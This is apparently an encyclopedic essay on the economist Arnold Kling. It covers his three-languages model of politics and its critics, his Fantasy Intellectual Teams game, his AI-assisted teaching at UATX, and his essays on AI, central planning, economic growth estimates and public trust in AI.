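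Kling says the axes describe how people talk about politics, and that people show loyalty to their tribe and gain status in it by using the right one. He does not say that the axes cause people's beliefs, that people think only in these terms, or that an ideology is nothing more than its axis. He applies the model only to politically aware present-day Americans. He also avoids explaining opinions by personality, because telling people that their beliefs come only from their psychology is another way to avoid listening to them.

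Kling thinks libertarians usually have the best answer, and he is neither a relativist nor a centrist. But he believes the progressive axis was the right one for the civil rights movement, and that the libertarian economist Milton Friedman was wrong to defend people's right to discriminate. He also credits conservatives on urban crime, where stricter policing seems to have had some success.

Kling's model predicts which words each tribe will use, but if every event fits all three axes, it can't predict what people will conclude from the facts. He tried to check the prediction about words in January 2013 by reading recent columns by the progressive E. J. Dionne, the conservative Victor Davis Hanson and the libertarian Nick Gillespie, and marking the passages that belonged to an axis. All three writers mostly used the axis he expected. When they used another, it was typically with sarcasm and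 never with enthusiasm.

Kling's analysis of columnists is weak evidence. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested analyzing the content of leading columnists' work. Kling thought that, ideally, one person would choose the columnists and another would mark the passages without knowing who wrote them. But he did both jobs himself, and he warns readers that this could bias the results. His markings suggest that the risk was real. Hanson stated that homeowners should have the right to own weapons comparable to those of criminals, and Kling listed this under civilization and barbarism. In a column by Gillespie, the same sentence could easily have counted as liberty against coercion.

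### Closure

Kling uses the word "closure" for a state in which people no longer feel any doubt when they meet someone who disagrees with them. They reach it by taking a position that their tribe will welcome, satisfying themselves that they can refute any argument against it, and then finding an explanation for why other people still don't accept it.

Suppose a study finds that tax cuts do not help the economy grow. Someone whose tribe favors tax cuts will search hard for mistakes in the method, while someone whose tribe opposes tax cuts will praise the study without checking. Both can keep their views this way, but they still have to account for the intelligent people who disagree with them, and Kling thinks the axes matter most here. A progressive reaches closure by deciding that opponents are at best indifferent to the oppressed, a conservative by deciding that opponents don't mind a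 slide into barbarism, and a libertarian by deciding that opponents don't mind the growth of government.

Psychologists have some evidence for this last step. Kling cites experiments from 2001 in which liberals and conservatives each believed they understood the other side better than the other side understood them. The blogger David McRaney calls this the "illusion of asymmetric insight". Kling warns that he probably shares this illusion and knows less about progressives and conservatives than he thinks.

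One of his remedies is the "ideological Turing test", which Caplan invented. A person passes by convincing a room of people with another ideology that he or she shares it. Kling says that a libertarian who called for a police state in a room of conservatives would fail at once, although some libertarians say conservatives want one. He thinks that speaking in the right axis would help, but would not be enough. A person would also need to know, for example, that progressives tend to revere science, conservatives the past and libertarians technology.

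He also advises saying that opponents are wrong but never that they are unreasonable, since the only person you are qualified to call unreasonable is yourself. He admits that people rarely call themselves unreasonable, and gives an example of doing so from his own teaching. Four athletes left school early for a game without telling him. He emailed them that he was taking five points off their grades, then realized he had never set a penalty for this and withdrew it.

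In the 2017 edition, Kling applies this to immigration. He writes that he favors open borders because he sees a job as a voluntary agreement that benefits both sides, wherever the worker was born. Conservatives fear that newcomers will overwhelm American culture, and progressives worry about the wages of low-skilled Americans. He thinks both groups are mistaken, but that their positions make sense given what each cares about.

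By 2025 he had changed his mind. He now tells new readers that he gets off "the libertarian train" when it heads toward utopianism, and that he does not endorse open borders. On that issue he disagrees with Caplan, who wrote *Open Borders*. Kling says he shares conservatives' respect for Chesterton's fence, the principle that you should not tear down a fence until you know why someone built it.

Kling also compares explanations of the 2008 financial crisis. Progressives tend to blame banks that exploited borrowers, conservatives a decline in lending standards, and libertarians the Federal Reserve or, in Kling's case, the rules on bank capital. He says he has never seen a research paper on the subject that surprised him, given its author's politics. He concludes that he is probably not objective about it either.

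### Donald Trump and a fourth axis

Donald Trump's victory in 2016 was a problem for the model. In Cato's 2017 edition, Kling kept the main theory but admitted that it was "not particularly helpful" in this case. Progressives and libertarians reacted as he would have expected, but conservatives split. Some saw Trump as a threat to the Constitution and to civil debate, while others thought Hillary Clinton was the greater danger to civilization.

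Both groups still used the conservative axis, so the model had correctly predicted their language, but it could not explain Trump's appeal. Kling suggested a different contrast, between "Bobos" and "anti-Bobos". Bobo is the journalist David Brooks's word for affluent, well-traveled people with bohemian tastes, who in Kling's phrase probably feel more at home in Prague than in Peoria. Trump's supporters distrusted foreign cultures, but above all they resented the Bobos, who resented them in return. Kling considered most progressives, conservatives and libertarians of the kind he described to be Bobos.

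In the third edition (August 2019), he suggested that the model might need a fourth axis, running from cosmopolitan elites to their opponents. Later that year, in the Cato Unbound essay, he doubted this because everyone agrees that oppression, barbarism and coercion are bad, but people disagree about whether it is bad to belong to an elite or to oppose one. He also thought populists knew what they were against much better than what they were for.

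### Replies and critics

The three people who responded to *Can We Improve Political Discourse?* broadly accepted Kling's account but disagreed more about what to do. Kling wanted people to move from "Demonization Mode" to "Persuasion Mode", and asked those who know better to begin by giving up political arguments on Twitter and Facebook.

Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution answered that the people who most need this advice are the least able to take it, because they would lose their friends. He put more hope in institutions, such as local groups that bring Democrats and Republicans together, and in redesigned social media. Kling agreed about the groups. He had just spoken at a Rotary Club in Houston, where members with different politics got along because they worked for the same charities. But he didn't know how to interest younger people in such clubs. He was less hopeful about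 social media, because even an accurate post can serve only to make people angry. He advised waiting at least three days before posting about current events.

Rauch has the better argument here, and Kling's own theory supports it. If people gain status by attacking other tribes, Kling is asking them to give up status, and most won't.

Nikki Usher, who studies journalism at the University of Illinois, wanted Kling to keep the fourth axis but base it on outlook. Usher defined locals as people who care mainly about their own surroundings and cosmopolitans as people who look outward, so a reporter in Washington can be parochial. Usher accepted Kling's model and thought such reporters were behaving like conservatives when they painted small-town Trump voters as barbarians. Kling replied that the reporters saw these voters as backward rather than barbaric, and that their favorite insults, such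 as "racist", belong to the progressive axis.

Donald Downs of the University of Wisconsin blamed universities for putting students' emotional comfort ahead of debate. Kling agreed, and said that some campus activists frame issues solely along the oppressor-oppressed axis. In the book he had warned against reducing an ideology to its axis. He may be right about these activists, but he gives no evidence, and they would probably not recognize themselves in his description.

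The programmer Ian Bicking finds the model useful but does not see himself in it. He often calls himself a liberal, yet he does not make sense of politics in terms of oppression. He proposes another axis for technocrats, who see a conflict between progress and superstition. This axis meets Kling's own standard better than the elite axis does, because hardly anyone favors superstition. Kling might place technocrats among the progressives who revere science or the libertarians who revere technology, but that would describe their attitudes rather than the language they use.

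Bicking also doubts the libertarian axis. He says anarchists talk about freedom and coercion too but have very different politics, so the axis must be too close to what libertarians say on the surface. This is a good objection if the axes are underlying value systems, as Bicking takes them to be. It matters less to Kling, who only meant to describe what people say.

### Fantasy Intellectual Teams and In My Tribe

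In *Fantasy Intellectual Teams* (2021), Kling proposed a game modeled on fantasy sports, in which people pick teams of real athletes and score points for what the athletes do in real games. In Kling's version, people would pick public intellectuals and score points when those intellectuals argued well. He argued that we decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, and that the wrong people had gained high status in universities and the media. He hoped the game would raise the status of better ones. An intellectual who spoke predictably in only one of the three languages would be a bad pick.

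Ten of Kling's readers drafted 150 people for a season that began on April 1. Kling reported that they picked the podcaster Joe Rogan first, Tyler Cowen second and Donald Trump 27th. An intellectual could score by coining a phrase that others used, stating a belief as a probability, or "steel-manning", which means presenting an opposing view in a way that its supporters would accept. The owners of Trump's team expected him to score by coining phrases.

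For a second contest in May, Kling's *Fantasy Intellectual Teams: version 2.0* proposed smaller teams and eight categories. Players could now also score by pointing out weaknesses in their own view, reconsidering an opinion, summarizing the research on both sides of a question, debating an opponent fairly, or playing devil's advocate in an interview. Points for ideas that started a discussion replaced points for catchphrases. Some of the praise for such an idea had to come from outside the tribe it appealed to.

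According to Kling's *Category Leaders*, a team earned two ranking points in each category for every team it beat and one for every tie, so no team could win by scoring heavily in only one category. Cowen and the law professor Cass Sunstein led the team that won the first contest. In May, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman each scored ten points for steel-manning, and the economist Emily Oster led in research with eight.

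In *Another edition of catching up with the FITS*, Kling says he wanted getting ahead to depend more on understanding reality. But the scoring mostly rewarded how people argued, not whether they were right. In an early proposal, Kling's *RFC*, players earned a point for stating odds even if they lost the bet, because stating odds shows that they have considered being wrong. A careful forecaster who was usually mistaken could therefore do very well. A reader also objected that the new rules would have given very little credit for the economist Robin Hanson's recent civil, point-by-point reply to a critic, which the reader thought was exactly what a public intellectual should do.

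Kling had started a series on the newsletter platform Substack to promote the project, and in November 2021 he moved all his blogging there. In *The blog has moved*, he explains that Substack made it easier to email posts to readers and that keeping up two sites was more work. He called the newsletter In My Tribe. The tribe is public intellectuals who think carefully, whatever their politics.

He considered giving up daily posts when he moved, but he kept them. Most are short, and some are longer essays. Every few days he collects links to other writers, with brief excerpts and his own comments, as he describes in *Why subscribe?*. The posts are free, and he says almost none of his readers pay. He was still publishing daily in November 2026, and Reletter's *In My Tribe* lists collections of links on public choice and on the clash of civilizations from that month.

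## Teaching, and how AI entered his writing

Since the sale of homefair.com, Kling has taught economics and statistics at the Berman Hebrew Academy, a Jewish school in Maryland. He also taught a course at George Mason University in 2004 and 2005. In early 2026 he was a visiting professor for a term at the University of Austin (UATX), a new private university in Texas. He had his students there use AI for reading, programming and grading.

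### A term at UATX

Kling taught two courses, Public Choice and Political Psychology, with fewer than 12 students in each. Public choice uses economics to study politics and assumes that voters and officials look after their own interests much as shoppers and firms do. In *How is teaching going?*, written about midway through the term, Kling says he wanted to move students away from the textbook picture in which markets fail and a wise government steps in. He thinks governments more often "subsidize demand, restrict supply", for example by helping people borrow to buy houses while limiting how many get built. The Public Choice readings included Friedrich Hayek on knowledge and Mancur Olson on why large groups find it hard to act together. The Political Psychology readings ranged from 1950s writers such as Eric Hoffer to current Substack newsletters.

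He modeled the classes on the honors seminars he had taken at Swarthmore, in which one or two students wrote papers on the week's reading and everyone discussed them. The papers were very good, but the discussions in Public Choice rarely worked, because Kling knew so much more than the students that he tended to take over and lecture. His students were also freshmen and sophomores, while Swarthmore students started these seminars as juniors. Political Psychology went better, even though it met at 8:30 in the morning, partly because he had less to say about the subject.

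In the most ambitious AI assignment, each Public Choice student had to build a "wax museum", a virtual museum of economists who would answer a visitor's questions about policy. They did this by "vibe coding", which means telling an AI in ordinary English what a program should do and letting it write the code. Kling cared more about what the students learned from building the museums than about the museums themselves, so he asked for regular status reports. At mid-term he was disappointed that few students had described what was easy or hard. In *My UATX term winds up*, he counts the project as a success, though he says most students never noticed that he cared more about the process. That verdict is generous, but several students did get frustrated with the AI, which he thought was good for them.

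He was happier with his practice exams. He wrote the first with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and sent it out shortly before a snow day. Students wrote their answers at home, gave them to an AI of their choice along with a grading prompt from Kling, and emailed him the answers and grades. They got full credit for finishing. Kling found the grades almost exactly what he would have given, and concluded that "AI grading definitely works". But most of the answers were good, so an AI that praised everything would also have looked accurate, and he doesn't say whether he graded the answers himself before seeing the AI's grades. For a real exam, he would want someone to watch the students, who might otherwise let an AI write their answers.

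Kling also tried AI as a writing tutor. As he describes in *Actually-existing UATX*, he first pasted student papers into Claude with a list of their faults, had Claude rewrite them, and forwarded the whole conversation to the student. He then decided that students should do their own rewriting, and wrote a prompt telling an AI to explain what to change and why. The prompt still asks for a suggested revision of every faulty phrase, so a student could leave much of the rewriting to the AI.

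Kling was most disappointed by how little work the students did outside class. At Swarthmore, he recalls, students did the required reading and often went to the library for more. At UATX, they did at most the required reading, and by the second half of the term only the student writing that day's paper was doing it. Kling does not blame laziness, since his students also had internships, frequent guest speakers and in some cases their own companies, including a defense business with outside investors.

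Kling may have contributed to the problem by encouraging "vibe-reading", in which a student discusses a book with an AI "without plowing through the original sources". He meant a long discussion that begins with a summary, but a busy student could easily stop there.

One student told Kling that to get everyone to do the reading, he would have to start each class with a short graded quiz. Kling refused to use coercion because he could not honestly say that his course was the best use of their time. This is decent of him, but it treats the reading as if it mattered only to the student doing it. In a seminar, everyone benefits when the others have prepared, and each student can enjoy a good discussion without preparing. So everyone has a reason to leave the reading to somebody else. Olson described this problem, and a quiz would have been one way to address it.

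UATX also made him grade on a strict curve. When he gave a student partial credit for late work, he had to lower a classmate's grade, and the classmate could see the drop on the course website. He admits he had never told students clearly how he would grade them.

He would still like a freshman economics sequence taught mostly by an AI assistant. When he asked Claude whether that was feasible, it estimated several months to a year of work. In *Why are you reading fewer books?*, a post from May 2026, he stood by his advice on reading and said that he reads far fewer books than he did ten years ago because other sources have become more compelling. In *The case against vibe-reading*, the blogger bigifftrue grants that reading a book now means giving up more of other things, but replies that people owe it to themselves to read some actual books.

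### The Social Code

Before going to Austin, Kling built an online seminar called *The Social Code*, about how people cooperate and compete. Users join an invented Professor Hartwell and four AI students, and can press "Call on Me" to ask a question at a break in the discussion, or "Office Hours" to talk to the professor alone at the end of a chapter.

In *Transforming Education*, Kling published a pitch to investors that Claude had written and a sample lesson on correlation that he and Claude had made together. The lesson has four students: Avery looks for systems, Blake looks for counterexamples, Casey brings in history, and Drew asks how ideas affect people at a disadvantage. When Blake asks why anyone cares about correlation if it doesn't prove causation, Hartwell, the teacher, answers that it still helps with prediction. Hartwell then explains how correlation can mislead, using the example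 that drivers with good credit have fewer accidents. Avery works out that conscientious people are probably good at both driving and paying bills.

Kling called it his Vanity Project because the aim was to teach the subject as he would. In *A Glimpse Inside the Vanity Project*, he explains that he writes the outline and a file of definitions, and Claude turns them into dialogue. He reads the result, changes his instructions and tries again, usually three or four times, which takes less than an hour. The outline's topics include personality, game theory, clans, banks and his own three languages of politics. He put off a larger plan, "Substack for Professors", in which Claude would interview other teachers and build seminars from their answers.

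According to the welcome page, the characters have strong opinions and "won't just agree with you". They are much tamer in the sample lesson. Blake is supposed to be the skeptic but mostly asks questions that lead to Hartwell's next point, and Hartwell keeps praising the students' remarks. A reader who works in AI and education commented under Kling's post that many schools have agreements forbidding AI tools for students, that some school boards would veto them, and that the animated version Kling imagined would cost more than schools could pay. The UATX students had no such obstacles, but Kling reported at mid-term that they had not taken advantage of the relevant chapters, which he had pointed out to them.

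### Chatbots and central planning

Kling's interest in AI goes back to Freddie Mac, where he had seen credit scores beat systems that copied human underwriters. He returned to this contrast in *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work*, an essay for the libertarian magazine Reason, online by May 2024. He explains that ChatGPT, like the credit scores, finds patterns in data instead of following rules people wrote. ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text. Kling compares it to someone laying down colored squares of cloth, knowing only which colors tend to appear near each other.

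He thought the great advance was that people could now use a computer in plain English. He wanted to judge essays by how well they dealt with opposing views, which is close to what he had tried to reward in Fantasy Intellectual Teams. Writing a program for this would have taken him months, but he got ChatGPT to do it after a few hours of refining prompts. He also imagined using AI to copy a great teacher such as Jaime Escalante, who got teenagers at a poor school through advanced calculus, and putting the copies in classrooms across the country. But he didn't trust detailed forecasts. He recalled that in 1995 many people expected the web to transform education and real estate quickly, and nobody predicted podcasts.

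In the essay, Kling mainly argued against the hope that AI could plan an economy. When he asked ChatGPT to summarize his views on the 2008 crisis, it mixed in other economists' explanations, and he took this as a sign that it did not know what the words meant. He argued that even a perfectly accurate machine would lack some of the knowledge needed to plan an economy. Following Hayek, he held that much of what people know about their work is scattered among them or impossible to put into words, and that some facts do not exist until people trade. For example, nobody knows how many people will want a new gadget at a given price until a company tries to sell it.

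The argument from Hayek is much stronger than the one about ChatGPT's mistake. Better models can get Kling's views right, but no amount of training data can show what customers will think of something nobody has sold yet. Kling did see a smaller use for AI in economics. Researchers could simulate thousands of varied artificial people and compare the effects of different policies, extending the kind of work Peter Howitt does.

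### Tyler Cowen's AI campus

In September 2025, Kling announced on his blog, In My Tribe, another essay on AI in the journal National Affairs. By the following January, he was writing about what AI should do to universities. Tyler Cowen, who co-founded Marginal Revolution, gave a lecture at UATX on January 8, 2026, which the university posted as *Tyler Cowen is bullish on AI education*. Kling described Cowen's ideas in a short essay, which Cowen excerpted in *Tyler Cowen's AI campus*.

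In this plan, each student chooses courses with a mentor every term. An AI can write the syllabus for any course, even one on Tudor England. If the college has a qualified teacher, that person teaches the course. Otherwise, the student can try learning it from ChatGPT, which also sets the tests. Cowen thinks that about a third of higher education should now go to learning how to work with AI. Kling agrees, because the technology is changing too fast for anyone to have settled on how best to use it.

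Kling allowed that he and Cowen might be wrong, and complained that professors who oppose AI lack humility. He then compared them to "dinosaurs muttering that the meteor is not going to matter to them". The comparison falls short of his old blog's promise to take the most charitable view of people who disagree with him.

Cowen's additions make the plan more moderate. The third spent on AI could overlap with other subjects, so a student might use AI to understand the *Odyssey* better. Students would still write for many hours without AI. A small college often cannot offer a course unless an AI teaches it, and Cowen suggested starting with two or three percent of credits. This proposal is hard to argue with, but Kling's own term of teaching suggests that finding a teacher is only part of the problem, since most of his students stopped doing the reading even though they had a willing teacher.

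### Beyond Language Models

In *Beyond Language Models*, which he had posted by August 19, 2026, Kling divides problems into three realms. LLMs have mastered the digital realm, he says, but the physical realm is more complex, and the social realm is more complex still because human culture changes so quickly. Cancer is a physical problem, perhaps with social causes. Education is a social problem, because students need motivation as well as good software. Even computer security is partly social, because anything that makes it easier for Kling to access his bank account also makes it easier for a criminal to impersonate him. He concludes, "I doubt that genuine artificial intelligence is close at hand."

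AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Kling could count mathematics, like software, as part of the digital realm and keep his argument. Progress in the physical realm has been slower. At least one drug found with AI has reached the last stage of testing in patients, but nobody has used AI to cure cancer.

A more basic weakness is that Kling shows only that some problems are very hard, yet concludes that genuine AI is far off. People have not cured cancer or solved the problems of education either, and nobody doubts that they are intelligent. He also underrates the social abilities LLMs already have, although he had written in his essay for Reason that chatbots connect with people emotionally far better than any earlier program.

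### Complexity and AI doom

Neither essay discusses AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity, or how governments should regulate AI, but their premises matter to that debate. The journalist Matthew Yglesias has observed that most AI optimists are really skeptics about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* uses complexity to argue directly against AI doom. It argues that even a superintelligent AI would face markets and societies that react to whatever it does, and that no amount of computing power can predict some of those reactions.

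Someone who takes the risk seriously can accept most of this. Hayek explained why a planner cannot run an economy well, but he did not show that a planner cannot seize one. The Soviet government planned badly for decades and still held on to power. An AI could also use markets instead of replacing them, by buying what it needed at market prices, paying people to do what it could not do itself, and learning from its mistakes as companies do. Doing harm also takes less knowledge than running things well. In Kling's own example of the bank account, a thief who impersonates a customer doesn't have to understand the bank.

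Kling also relies on trial and error. He trusts markets more than officials because firms that make bad decisions lose money and have to change. That works when someone survives the mistake, but people who fear AI doom think the first serious one could be the last. Nobody can predict how an innovation will turn out, which counts against confident predictions of safety as well as of disaster. Kling's premises give better support to the idea that dangerous AI will take longer to arrive than to the idea that it would be harmless.

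### Measuring AI's effect on the economy

Kling is more willing to expect large changes when he writes about economic growth. In an October 24, 2026, post, summarized in EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI's Economic Effects*, he criticized a method start-ups use to impress investors. They multiply the total addressable market, which is everything customers now spend on a type of product, by the share they hope to win and by their profit margin.

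Economists can do something similar for AI. In Kling's example, AI applies to 20 percent of industries, helps with half the tasks in them, and makes those tasks 90 percent more productive. Multiplying the three gives a gain of 9 percent for the whole economy, or less than 1 percent a year over ten years. Kling says this is roughly how Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, arrived at his low estimate. Acemoglu's figures are lower than those in the example. According to MIT Sloan, he concluded that AI could profitably do about 5 percent of tasks and would raise productivity by roughly 0.7 percent in total over ten years.

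Kling objects that the method counts only industries that already exist. In 1900, fewer than 15 percent of American homes had indoor plumbing, so someone estimating the market for washing machines might have concluded it was zero. He makes a similar point about Ford's assembly line, which in 1913 cut the time to make a car from 12 hours to 90 minutes. If building cars took up, say, 1 percent of the country's work, saving seven-eighths of that work would have looked like a gain of less than 1 percent. But cheaper cars created a much larger car industry by the mid-1920s.

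He is right that this makes such estimates too low when a technology creates new industries. But he offers no estimate of his own, and his examples are all technologies that succeeded. Ford's effect was clear within about a decade, but plumbing and electricity took more than half a century to change American homes. Kling's theory of patterns of sustainable specialization and trade gives a reason to expect delays, because entrepreneurs have to discover the new kinds of work one by one. So Acemoglu's estimate could be roughly right for the next ten years but far too low for the next fifty.

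### Could AI end the post-truth era?

On November 1, 2026, Kling asked whether AI could become a source that people of all parties trust, as many Americans once trusted the television newsman Walter Cronkite. EconoTimes' *Kling Says Trust in AI Could Help End the Post-Truth Era* reports that he was responding to people choosing news that suits their politics and losing faith in institutions. He also discussed Cowen's proposal that universities, journals and prize committees use AI to check their own work.

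Kling used Claude to research 20th-century American history and thought its answers favored progressive reformers. Its answers included more about the mistreatment of Black people, women and workers than he would have included. He considered the emphasis on Black people justified and thought the reformers were mostly right until 1964, but he credited markets with most of the improvement for women and workers. He did not think trusting Claude on this history would turn anyone into a left-wing radical.

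Kling expected both the left and conservatives to have reasons to distrust AI. The left could lose influence if AI exposes errors in research the left likes, and conservatives may distrust the texts that models are trained on and the employees who refine the models. Kling said he would favor public trust in AI if models tested claims associated with the left more carefully.

That condition would make a shared source less likely. A progressive could read the same history, decide that Claude gave markets too much credit, and ask for more careful testing of claims from the right. Kling's evidence of bias is mainly that Claude weighed the past differently than he does, and *The Three Languages of Politics* warns readers against this kind of confidence. A fairer test would be to have AI check claims from both sides by the same standard and ask people on each side whether it had described their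 views accurately.
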